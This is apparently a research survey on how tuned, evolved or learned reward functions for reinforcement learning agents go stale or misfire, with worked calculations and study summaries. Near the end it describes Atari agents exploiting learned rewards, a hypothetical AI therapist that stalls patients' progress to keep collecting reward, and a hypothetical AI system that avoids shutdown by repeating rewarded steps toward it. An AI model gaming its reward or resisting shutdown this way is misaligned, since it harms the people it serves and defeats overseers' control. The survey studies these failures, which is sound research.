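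Learning still helps when the reward ranks the options correctly. If p drops to zero, the agent with a bonus of 0.3 switches once it learns from experience that boxes are empty. A long life and a good learning method help after such a change, but not while p is between 0.1 and 0.4.

A better model of the world has the same drawback. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers agents that plan with a learned model of their actions' outcomes. Improving that model usually helps them act competently in new situations, but if the reward they plan with is systematically biased, it can do harm by making them pursue the wrong goal more competently. The paper also recounts an experiment in which agents collected many keys at test time, although most were no longer useful for opening boxes.

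The key collectors are an example of goal misgeneralization, which resembles staleness but has a different source. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the training reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that only correlated with it during training. One agent trained to reach a coin that was always in the same place went to that place even when the coin was elsewhere. With a stale reward, the agent pursues what the reward specifies, but the reward itself is wrong. If the coin agent kept learning in the new world, it could still improve because it would stop earning reward when it missed the coin, whereas an agent with a stale reward would keep being rewarded for the wrong behavior.

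### Which changes do harm

Many changes leave a tuned reward as useful as before. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally separates these from harmful changes. It calls an environment "distinguishing" if pursuing a proxy goal there leads to different behavior than pursuing the true goal. A shift is dangerous when the share of distinguishing environments is close to zero in training and close to one in use. In the two-loop example with a bonus of 0.3, only environments with p between 0.1 and 0.4 are distinguishing, so a search run only at p = 0.9 would not reveal the problem.

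Changes to the world fall into four groups. The first is harmless because it consists of variation that the design environments already included. For example, the boxes can be in any two corners, and the search scored every reward across all six layouts. This variation can also include changes during a life. In the step condition of Boxes, food appears only halfway through the agent's life, and the winning reward suits that because every design environment had the same timing.

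Even in familiar environments, a tuned reward is safe only while the mix of environments stays roughly the same. Running between two boxes gets the agent more food on average over the six layouts, but not when the boxes are 15 steps apart. If every new environment had that layout, a reward that encourages running would misdirect the agent, even though the design environments included that layout.

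The other three groups are broken causal links, altered rates and altered schedules. Nobody has tested the published rewards under these changes, so the predicted effects are calculations and informed guesses.

#### A broken causal link

A causal link breaks when the means no longer leads to the end, as when boxes stop holding food. How much the agent loses depends on what else it could be doing. In the original Boxes world there is no other food, so an agent that keeps opening empty boxes loses nothing under the designer's objective. In Key-Box, the link would break if boxes opened without a key. An agent that still fetched the key first would mainly waste the steps spent getting it.

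Foraging offers a more drastic case. Singh and colleagues made each new worm appear in a different corridor from the last, so a bonus for actions the agent hadn't taken recently led it to food. Suppose instead that each new worm appeared where the agent had just eaten. The agent with the fitness-based reward, which got stuck in the original world, should now do extremely well, because its model correctly predicts food where it found food before. After its first few meals, it could eat on nearly every step.

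The tuned reward would draw the agent away from this supply. Consider a circuit of n steps that includes one meal and never repeats an action in the same state. Each action then comes round again after n steps, so the average reward per step is

$$0.989\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) + \frac{0.147}{n} = 0.989 - \frac{0.842}{n}$$

Staying put and eating on every step is a circuit of length 1, which earns a reward of 0.147 per step. A circuit of 20 steps earns about 0.947 per step but yields one-twentieth as much food. Longer circuits always earn more per step, so the agent would keep wandering past an endless supply of worms. The formula ignores some details of how the agent plans, but the difference in reward is too large for them to change this result.

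#### Altered rates

Here the means still works, but the quantities that determined its value have changed. Singh and colleagues chose the closing rate in Boxes so that running between boxes would be better than waiting at one. If boxes closed faster, waiting would become the better choice. The table applies the reward from the constant condition to two boxes 5 steps apart, assuming that no moves fail.

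| Chance of closing per step | Steps per meal, waiting at one box | Steps per meal, running between boxes | Reward per step, waiting | Reward per step, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (original) | 12 | About 10 | −0.006 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 7.3 | 0.026 | 0.043 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 7.1 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7.0 | 0.083 | 0.039 |

At 0.25, the agent would get more food by waiting, but the reward still slightly favors running, so an agent that followed it would eat about a sixth less than it could. At 0.5, waiting earns more reward as well as more food, so the agent would behave correctly. The old reward favors running mainly because it is higher when the other box is open. When boxes close within two steps on average, the agent hardly ever finds the other one open, so this difference has little effect. As in the two-loop example, a moderate change does more harm than a large one.

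Changes to other rates may matter more. In Hungry-Thirsty, only a narrow range of thirst penalties worked better than no penalty, so a penalty tuned for thirst that returns after about ten steps may not suit an environment where thirst returns after three or thirty.

#### An altered schedule

In Non-stationary ABC, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes in every training life. The reward that Zheng and colleagues trained came to discourage the object that was still best shortly before each swap.

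Suppose the swap came every 400 episodes instead. Around episode 250, the reward would start to discourage the best object, although that object would remain the best for another 150 episodes. How much the agent loses depends on what the reward network does when the expected swap doesn't happen. If it soon returns to rewarding the best object, the agent loses a few episodes. If it keeps discouraging that object until the swap occurs, the agent could spend much of those 150 episodes on other objects, and lose 2 points each time it chose the worst one over the best.

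If swaps came every 100 episodes, the first would come before any preparation. The network receives the extrinsic rewards as input, so it could still respond after the values changed. But its training included no unexpected swaps, and nobody knows how it would react to one.

#### A change in the agent

A reward also fits the agent it was selected for, so changing the agent can spoil it even if the world stays the same. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, describe this as overfitting, the term for a machine-learning model that fits its training data too closely to work well elsewhere. They treat the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment together as a "learning context". A reward r₁ is overfit to a context D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse in D₁ but better over a wider range of contexts D:

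$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_1] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_2] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_1] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_2]$$

Booth and colleagues found that some rewards in the Hungry-Thirsty domain worked well with a discount factor of 0.8 but poorly with 0.99.

Overfitting and staleness overlap, but a reward can go stale even if it was tuned correctly. If every box held food when the designers ran their search, a bonus for opening boxes could have been the best choice across all the environments that existed then. The bonus counts as overfit only if the wider range D includes environments that came later.

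### A stale reward that still works

A stale reward is not always harmful, even when a link breaks completely. In Hungry-Thirsty, the agent needs water only because it cannot eat while thirsty. If that rule disappeared, the agent would best meet the designer's objective by going to the food and eating on every remaining step, without ever drinking.

The best reward that Singh and colleagues published still contains a penalty for thirst that no longer serves any purpose. But its highest value, 1.0, is for a meal that leaves the agent thirsty, so an agent that stays at the food and never drinks would receive the maximum reward on every step. If it went to drink, it would miss several meals and then receive half as much for each meal until it was thirsty again. The behavior that maximizes the stale reward therefore also maximizes the designer's objective.

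The result would hold even if the two values for meals were swapped, with 0.5 for a thirsty agent and 1.0 for one that had drunk. This matters because the 1.0 applied to only about one meal in ten during tuning, so its exact value had little effect on the search and may have been luck. Suppose the water is 5 steps from the food. Fetching a drink takes 11 steps, so the agent misses 11 meals worth 0.5 each, or 5.5 in total. It has a 59% chance of getting back before thirst returns, and would then eat about ten meals worth an extra 0.5 each. The average gain is about 3, less than the 5.5 lost, so the trip isn't worth it.

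The old penalty could still slow the agent down early in life. Before it finds the food, ending thirst is one of the few ways to improve its reward, so it may learn to stay near the water for a while. But the penalty is only 0.04 per step, and once the agent has eaten a few times, the reward for meals far outweighs it.

The two-loop agent differs in that it earns its bonus by spending steps it could have used to gather food, and the bonus is large enough to determine which it pursues. In the altered Hungry-Thirsty, drinking also takes time away from eating, but the reward for eating is so much higher that the agent never gives up meals to avoid thirst.

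### The assumption inside exploration bonuses

General exploration bonuses can also go stale, even though designers don't tune them to particular environments. A count-based bonus rewards states the agent has rarely visited, and a prediction-error bonus rewards outcomes it failed to predict. Both rest on the assumption that the unfamiliar is worth visiting. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) objects that novelty means uncertainty, which is not necessarily useful. It cites research suggesting that people are motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by uncertainty itself.

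In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) built an environment in which the assumption fails. A machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. When the machine starts up, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays dark. In play mode, each button press displays a random color and a digit that depends on the button. The agent already knows this rule, so it has nothing to learn from watching.

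An agent that inspects gives up no information, because it could imitate the display by tossing coins. An agent that plays can still hear the alarm, but silence never settles the question, since the alarm might always ring later. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative. Yet several standard rewards favor play:

- The count-based reward is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has seen N times before. The active display produces more kinds of observation, so over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes this reward skips inspection.
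- Two rewards for hard-to-predict observations favor play at every discount factor between 0 and 1, because the random colors stay unpredictable however long the agent watches.
- Empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe, favors play because the buttons go on affecting the display.

A curiosity bonus may not fade as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, though designers often expect it to. With the display, the agent can know the rule perfectly and still fail to predict the next color, so it never stops receiving a reward for surprise.

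Rewards for learning do better here. Information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, favors inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Such a reward also requires assumptions, including a list of possible worlds and a starting probability for each. The exact form of the reward matters too. In another example, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once or only three of them, one at a time. Two related rewards for changes in belief favor learning three, because they give more total reward for several small changes than for a single large one.

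Viteri and colleagues built the alarm environment to expose these failures, so it doesn't show how often they occur elsewhere. They also study policies that maximize each reward exactly, but a real agent might gather other information while learning such a policy. They judge policies by the information the agent acquires, but if nothing in the designer's objective depends on the alarm, an agent that skips inspection does no worse on that objective.

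Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, relate novelty more directly to the designer's objective. They observe that two states can earn similar curiosity bonuses even though exploring from one leads to high extrinsic returns and exploring from the other does not. Designers usually multiply the bonus by a single fixed weight, which treats both states alike. Nguyen and Nguyen instead learn a weight for each state, which rises where the bonus tends to come before high extrinsic returns. They report faster and steadier learning than with a fixed weight on grid tasks with sparse extrinsic reward. This supports the view that novelty is more useful in some parts of an environment than in others. The method can identify those parts only after the agent has earned some extrinsic reward, because until then all returns are zero and there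 is no correlation to measure.

A learned reward for exploration carries more specific assumptions. The reward learned in Zheng and colleagues' Empty Rooms experiment, for example, stops encouraging exploration once the agent finds a goal, because each training life had only one. In a world with a second, more valuable goal, a count-based bonus might lead an agent to it, while the learned reward would probably keep the agent returning to the first.

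## What happened in studies where the environment changed

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of staleness, which would tune a reward in one set of environments, freeze it, break a regularity it encodes, and measure how well agents then do by the designer's objective. The nearest experiments froze a reward and changed something else. Sorg and colleagues moved tuned rewards between two small foraging worlds, and the rewards kept working. Zheng and colleagues reversed the agents' controls, which did little harm. Booth and colleagues found that performance fell when the discount factor changed, but the discount factor is part of the agent, not the environment.

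The remaining evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from simulations in which agents inherit their rewards with small random changes, and more successful agents have more offspring. Selection usually continues after the environment changes, so the results don't separate how much an outdated reward harms agents from how quickly evolution replaces it.

### When actions reverse their effects

In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* (2005), Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues studied simulated animals with one or two internal drives, such as energy. Each drive has ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0 and loses a tenth of its value at every step. An action adds 0.1 to a drive, subtracts 0.1 or leaves it unchanged. Repeating an action that adds 0.1 is therefore just enough to keep a full drive at 1.0.

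Evolution tuned a reward for moving from one drive level to another. Each animal learned by Q-learning for at least 10,000 cycles before being tested. In the test, it started at the lowest drive level and had to reach the highest and stay there. A perfect score was 10 with one drive and 20 with two. Animals in the comparison group had no reward and did not learn. They inherited their Q-tables, so evolution set the value of each action directly.

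When actions kept the same effects, both approaches could produce perfect animals with one drive. With two drives and a strict scoring rule, direct evolution of the Q-table found no perfect solution even after 50,000 generations.

The experimenters then inverted the effect of every action in each new generation, so an action that had raised a drive now lowered it. After some early fluctuations, the populations with evolved rewards produced individuals with perfect scores generation after generation. Scores in the populations with inherited Q-tables stayed low and unstable. Even when the inversion came only once in 600 generations, these populations' average and best scores dropped suddenly each time.

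An inherited Q-table works like a fixed policy, so its best action becomes its worst when the effects of actions are inverted. An animal with an evolved reward starts each life without a preferred action and learns which one currently satisfies the drive. Damoulas and colleagues conclude that genes should not fully specify behavior when the effects of actions are volatile.

The comparison is biased toward the reward, though, because only the animals with rewards could learn. The inherited Q-tables may have done poorly more because those animals couldn't learn than because evolution stored its knowledge in a Q-table. A fairer comparison would use animals that inherit a Q-table and keep learning from a reward. Damoulas and colleagues cite earlier experiments with inborn behavior in which fitness swung widely each time the environment changed, and they attribute the swings to the need to unlearn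 the old behavior first.

More importantly, the inversions did not make the knowledge in the reward stale. A full drive was good in every generation, and only the way to fill it changed, much as the controls were reversed in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Making that knowledge stale would have required changing which level was healthy, for example by making a full drive harmful.

In one version, a small neural network computed the reward from the old level, the new level and the action, so evolution could have produced a reward for a particular action, which would also have encoded the fact that kept changing. Such a reward would have been right in one generation and wrong in the next, so selection would have worked against it. Because the world alternated so quickly, both versions of it were effectively among the design environments. Slower change is more dangerous in this respect, because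 a reward for the action itself could remain useful for hundreds of generations before the inversion came.

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a population whose members were initially rewarded for a behavior that turned out to be detrimental. They abandoned it, and they also responded appropriately to new items in their world. But their reward function kept changing as they learned, without outside intervention, so the result is about recovering from a bad reward, not the harm of keeping one.

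### When selection stops maintaining a reward

A reward can also become wrong while the world stays the same. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulated a world of adaptive and non-adaptive organisms in which natural selection was the only feedback. Each adaptive organism inherited two neural networks. The first chose the organism's actions and could change during its life. The second stayed fixed and evaluated the organism's situation to guide the first network's learning, so it served as an inherited reward.

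Populations that both learned and evolved were more successful than those that did only one. Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

Damoulas and colleagues quote their account of how an inherited reward can deteriorate in such a population. Once organisms are born knowing how to evade carnivores, they no longer need to learn it. A mutation that makes the evaluation network misjudge carnivores then does them no harm, because the action network's inborn behavior keeps them safe, and so selection does not remove the mutation.

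This can happen without any change in the environment, so it isn't strictly staleness, but it does affect what happens after a change. If carnivores began to hunt differently and the inborn escape no longer worked, the organisms would have to learn a new one using an evaluation that had become unreliable. A reward that has survived many generations may therefore be less reliable than its age suggests, at least for situations that inborn behavior has been handling.

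### Rewards that evolved under different conditions

Another indirect approach is to compare rewards that evolved in separate worlds. If a different world produces a different reward, an agent that uses the first world's reward in the second should perform worse, but the comparison doesn't measure how much worse.

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) built a two-dimensional world in which agents gain energy by eating and lose it by living and moving. Each agent needs at least one item of food every 500 to 1,000 steps. An agent with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and no one ranks the agents or picks the parents. Each child inherits its parent's reward with some mutation. The reward has two weights, one for food eaten and one for the force of the agent's movements.

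The weight on food became positive, as expected. The weight on movement became either slightly negative, like fatigue, or strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya found the positive values surprising because rewarding movement can make agents too active, which wastes energy. The rewards for movement were smaller when food was scarcer or periodically moved to a new place. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, presumably because even badly motivated agents could survive.

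Some runs also included food worth a fifth of the normal energy, and others included poison that took away 0.4 units. The rewards for these less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. If the normal food later disappeared and the poor food became the staple, agents would depend on a part of the reward that selection had tuned only loosely.

#### Moving predators and fixed pitfalls

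The second simulation, from Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators that evolve rewards of their own. Each agent learns its behavior from scratch with a randomly initialized neural network, so only the reward passes from parent to child. In slightly simplified form, the reward is

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,f + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

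Here n is the number of items eaten, f is the strength of the agent's movement, and the two s terms measure how close the nearest prey and the nearest predator are, from 0 (out of range) to 1 (contact). A negative w_pred acts as fear. At −20, for instance, a prey agent loses 2 points of reward for each step in contact with a predator. The four weights start near zero and evolve.

Over five runs of 10.24 million steps, the prey often evolved a fear of predators. In two runs, however, most prey evolved a positive weight on predators and a strong positive weight on other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in groups had partly replaced individual escape. When predators had wider mouths, which let them catch prey more easily, both fear and the attraction to other prey grew stronger.

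Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with pitfalls that never move. An agent that falls into one loses 10 units of energy, as much as ten items of food provide, and prey need 20 to 30 units to reproduce. The weight on seeing a pitfall became positive in all five reported runs, although an obvious prediction is that agents would evolve to dislike pitfalls.

Their explanation is that food gathers around the pitfalls, probably because new food appears at random places and few agents near a pitfall live long enough to eat it. An agent that approaches a pitfall risks falling in but finds more to eat, and some agents survived three or four falls. The evolved weight combines the danger of the pit with the value of the nearby food, just as the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty combined several facts in one number.

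The pitfall reward is therefore a good candidate for going stale. If food stopped gathering around the pits, an agent with the evolved reward would still be drawn to them and would risk falling for no benefit. Kanagawa and Doya did not test this. They evolved the predator and pitfall populations separately and did not transfer rewards between the two worlds.

The two worlds also differ in too many ways to show why fear evolved in only one of them. Predators move, kill, and multiply when prey are plentiful, while pitfalls do none of these and also concentrate the food. Testing a fixed pit that killed at once, or a moving hazard that only drained energy, would help separate these factors.

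Kanagawa and Doya's main comparisons excluded any run in which a species died out, which left only 5 of the 13 runs in the world with the most food. That is reasonable for describing rewards that persist, but the excluded runs are where one might expect rewards to do the most harm.

One of these extinctions occurred in a world with wide-mouthed predators. The predators had high weights on eating and on seeing prey when the prey population suddenly collapsed, and they died out soon after two million steps. A strong appetite would help a predator while prey are plentiful, but many such predators together can destroy their own food supply. The collapse changed the environment that these appetites had suited, but with a single run and no comparison group, it is hard to say how much the rewards contributed to the extinction.

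### Other evolving agents

The predators' extinction illustrates a problem that the founding experiments avoided by placing only one agent in each world. When agents share a world, each agent's environment includes the others' behavior. If the others learn or evolve, that environment changes even when the ground, food and rules stay the same.

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, state this formally. From the point of view of agent i, the environment is

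$$E^i = p\left(s^i_{t+1} \mid s^i_t,\; a^i_t,\; \pi^{-i}\right)$$

which is the probability of its next state, given its current state, its own action, and the policies π^{−i} of all the other agents. If those policies are fixed, so is the environment, and the optimal reward problem has its usual form. Once the other agents change their policies, E^i changes, and with it the reward that gives the highest fitness. Evolution then adjusts everyone's rewards, which changes their behavior and shifts the best reward again. Abrantes and colleagues conclude that there is no clear fixed point for the evolution of rewards to reach.

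An example with invented numbers shows how the best reward can reverse even when the food supply stays the same. Suppose 100 agents split between two feeding grounds, and every 1,000 steps the north provides 60 items of food and the south 40. If 80 agents prefer the north, they get 0.75 items each, while those in the south get 2, so a newborn does better preferring the south. If only 20 agents prefer the north, they get 3 items each, while those in the south get 0.5, so a newborn does better preferring the north.

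The example also shows that the best reward may stop changing. With 60 agents in the north and 40 in the south, each agent gets exactly one item, so neither taste has an advantage. The population can stay in balance with a mixture of rewards, even though no single reward is best for everyone. Under co-evolution, the best reward depends on the other agents, but whether it keeps changing depends on the world they live in.

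In the run of Kanagawa and Doya's predator simulation that they examined most closely, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. One relied mainly on staying in groups, while the other feared predators more, turned away from them more sharply and lived more alone. The two coexisted for millions of steps, and the more fearful lineage became the larger one between eight and nine million steps. Kanagawa and Doya think a strategy can succeed because it is the opposite of the majority's.

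Predator and prey numbers in the simulation rise and fall in a cycle of roughly a million steps. The prey go through 473 to 501 generations in the whole simulation, or one about every 21,000 steps, so a cycle spans almost 50 prey generations but only about five predator generations. The danger a prey agent faces therefore changes little during its life. Its descendants may face a very different level of danger, but selection has some time to adjust their fear. Predators have far fewer generations to adjust before the trend in prey numbers reverses.

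One way to handle a changing environment is to reward fitness itself rather than the means of achieving it. Abrantes and colleagues propose a fixed reward based directly on the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, including copies carried by relatives. They argue that this reward is always aligned with fitness, though it isn't guaranteed to be the optimal one. In two simple simulated worlds, agents that learned from it survived and reproduced their genes better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm.

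Their reward comes from outside the agent and requires information about its genes and relatives that a simulation can provide but nature can't. Outdated facts about food or predators can't mislead the agent through this reward, but without the head start that a tuned reward offers, each agent has to discover for itself which actions help it survive.

### Inherited tastes and reflexes in animals

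In what biologists call an evolutionary trap, a cue that once led animals to good choices leads them to bad ones after their environment changes rapidly. These traps resemble rewards that no longer suit the environment, but many involve reflexes, which are closer to fixed policies and can fail even when no reward is involved.

Sea turtle hatchlings are a familiar example. They emerge at night and crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. On a developed coast, streetlights and buildings can be brighter, and many hatchlings crawl inland and die. Hatchlings crawl toward the light on their first trip, before they have learned anything from a reward, so the case is better evidence about inherited policies than about inherited goals.

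Sweetness is a better match. Hungry rats will learn a new task to get water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. The rats could not have inherited this behavior, so the sweet taste must be acting as a reward. In nature, sweetness generally indicates sugar, but saccharin provides the taste without the sugar. A reward can therefore keep teaching behavior without the benefit that presumably made it evolve. These results don't show a loss of fitness, since laboratory rats usually get enough food anyway.

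An inherited reward may also assign no penalty to a new danger. Kanagawa and Doya mention Darwin's observation that Galápagos finches, which had evolved without predators, had no fear of humans. A bird that lets a hunter walk up to it can be killed before it learns to avoid people. But tameness alone doesn't show that the reward lacked something. The finches may have found the sight of a large animal no more unpleasant than the sight of a rock, which would be a gap in the reward, or they may have lacked an automatic escape response. To tell these apart, one would have to test whether the birds learn new ways to avoid a person who has not yet harmed them.

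### The missing experiment

Only a few additions would make the pitfall simulation a direct test. Experimenters could take the weights that evolved where food gathers around pits, switch off mutation and selection, and give the weights to new, untrained agents. Half the agents would live in the original world and half in a world with the same pits and the same amount of food, but none of it near a pit. The designer's objective could be the energy an agent gathers over a lifetime of fixed length, minus the energy it loses in falls.

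A drop in the score between the two worlds would not be enough, because the new world might simply be harder for any agent. The experimenters would also have to evolve a fresh reward in the new world and compare the two rewards there:

$$\text{loss from staleness} = J_{\text{new}}(r_{\text{new}}) - J_{\text{new}}(r_{\text{old}})$$

J_new is the average score in the new world, r_old is the reward that evolved with food around the pits, and r_new is the reward that evolved without food there. A third group, rewarded only for food, would show whether the outdated knowledge is worse than no knowledge. A fourth group, with the old weights but the pitfall weight set to zero, would show whether that weight causes the loss.

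The test should also reduce the food near the pits in small steps. In the earlier example with boxes and gathering, a moderate fall in the chance of food did more harm than a fall to zero, so testing only the extreme case could miss the greatest harm. Varying how long agents live would test the other main prediction, that more learning makes the loss larger when the reward ranks the options wrongly.

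The Boxes environment would be an easier place to start, since it is small and the best rewards found for it are already published. Experimenters would need to add a second source of food, because agents there have no better option than opening boxes, and then repeat the search for the best reward. After that, they would only have to lower the chance that a closed box holds food and count the meals.

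## Rewards that contain people's beliefs about means

People can also put knowledge of how to succeed into a reward, without any automated search. Suppose an AI assistant learns what Alice likes from her choices, and she picks vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want because they lead to something else.

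In their notation, r is a reward that expresses only the terminal goals, so it corresponds to the designer's objective. The agent instead learns from a proxy, r̂, that also pays for instrumental goals:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

V* is the value function of an agent that acts as well as possible. Marklund and colleagues judge an agent by its average reward per step over an endless life, so V* is the total amount by which future rewards exceed that average. The constants c (which must be positive) and k rescale and shift r̂, which doesn't change the best policy. The degree of mixing is β, and the proxy would match r at β = 0 and consists entirely of value at β = 1.

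### How a little mixing can ruin the result

Their example has three states. The agent gets no reward in the common state. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε on each step and arrives at the instrumental goal, where it gets a reward of −1 on each step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The agent then spends 15 steps on average in the common state, so a round trip takes 17 steps and earns 19 points, or about 1.12 per step. The worst it can do is to stay at the instrumental goal forever and lose 1 per step. Their formulas give these numbers:

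| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average per step, round trips | Average per step, staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| Value V* (common state set to 0) | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 | – | – |
| Proxy with 10% value | 0 | 0.78 | 19.9 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| Proxy with 20% value | 0 | 2.55 | 19.8 | 1.31 | 2.55 |

The instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal is one step away. When value makes up 10% of the proxy, the agent still maximizes the proxy by making round trips. At 20%, it does so by staying at the instrumental goal, which is the worst possible behavior under r. The switch happens at about 13%, or at about 0.2% when M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed, nonzero degree of mixing, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to this worst behavior.

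The agent can collect the reward of 2.55 on every step, but it gets the 20 only once in 17 steps. This is consistent with the limit on losses from the two-loop example, where a small bonus could do only a little harm, because the bonus here is large. The proxy reward exceeds r by 3.55 on each step at the instrumental goal, and the agent's average under r falls by 2.12.

Two properties make an environment this sensitive:

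- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

If the wait in the common state were 2 steps instead of 15, the proxy would have to contain about 63% value before the agent stopped making round trips.

### How a learned reward picks up the mixture

Designers often add rewards for means by hand to speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues concentrate on rewards learned from human choices, where the mixing can happen without anyone intending it. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behavior and picks the better one. The method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips:

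$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\left(\sum_t r(s_t) - \sum_t r(s'_t)\right)$$

Here h and h′ are the clips, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The method searches for the reward that best predicts the person's choices.

But people may also consider what will happen after each clip ends. Suppose one clip ends in the common state and the other at the instrumental goal. Someone who knows what comes next will prefer the second clip, even though nothing good has happened in it yet. The method has no term for what happens after a clip, so it assigns a higher reward to the instrumental goal.

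Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward is pure value, apart from a constant, in the simplest case, where people compare single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data. With this reward, the agent in the three-state world with ε = 1/15 gets the worst result whenever M is more than about 1.08. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

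The first of these results holds whatever values people attach to states, so the reward would also contain their mistaken beliefs. But the bad outcome doesn't require such mistakes, because its proof assumes that people judge every state's value correctly. Both results rest on a plausible model of how people choose, not on data about real choices.

Some evidence comes from Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can never return to the goal, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely. The trained agent stayed on the top rung. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that it also received reward for near misses. Marklund and colleagues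 count rewarding near misses as a separate fault.

Their other two cases are hypothetical. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If its learned reward function rewards each short success, and cured patients leave, it gets the most reward by never moving on to the longer exercises. In the second, people want an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards steps toward shutdown. The system can then get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. It would avoid shutdown because of the reward for approaching it, whereas the usual argument is that an AI system would avoid shutdown to pursue some other goal.

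Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. Their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state world, and they leave a more general one to future work.

### Mixtures that nobody has tested

Opening boxes is also a means, but the search kept a reward for it because agents that learned from that reward ate more in the design environments. In the three-state world, a search would reject the proxy with 20% value, provided the agents lived long enough to learn to stay at the instrumental goal. Fitting a reward to people's choices tests how well the reward predicts those choices, not how an agent behaves after learning from it.

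The failure occurs even though the three-state world stays the same throughout and the person's beliefs about it are correct, whereas a stale reward worked well until the world changed. The instrumental goal is worth 16.8 only if the agent moves on after reaching it, but a reward for being there gives the agent a reason to stay.

A reward that contains some value could pass a test and still fail later if the wait in the common state changes. The proxy with 10% value is harmless when that wait averages 15 steps. If the wait grew to 25 steps and the proxy stayed the same, the agent would earn more by staying at the instrumental goal.

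Human beliefs about means can also be more useful than what a search finds. Metoyer tested the reward from the evolutionary search on a new task that involved finding a key and opening a locked door. The reward beat three alternatives, including the task reward alone, but it led to a solution in only 4 of 20 runs. An older reward, whose designer had specified the key and the locked door as the events that mattered, led to a solution in all 20.

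The search also did not protect agents from a shortcut that was absent while it ran. Metoyer added an action that reset the agent's internal needs, which gave the agent the whole intrinsic reward at once. On one of the original tasks, average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with no intrinsic reward.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

A designer who writes a reward by hand usually tries it, watches the agent that learns from it, and adjusts the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Booth and colleagues also studied how well the resulting rewards suit other learning algorithms.

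Booth and colleagues first ran a computer experiment in Hungry-Thirsty with 5,196 rewards. They trained Q-learning agents on each reward and ranked the rewards, then changed one setting, such as the learning rate, and ranked them again. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards, and τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement, because each score averaged only ten runs, but the most extreme differences persisted when they repeated those comparisons with many more runs.

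Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same world. Afterwards, they tested all the rewards each person had tried with standard versions of three algorithms. They called a submitted reward overfit if one the person had rejected did clearly better with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) submitted an overfit reward. One participant rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

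The 68% figure depends on a fairly low threshold. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more points over 5,000 episodes, or four more well-fed steps per 200-step episode, with at least one of the three algorithms. The test also didn't include the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it doesn't show that the submitted rewards were the best ones for those.

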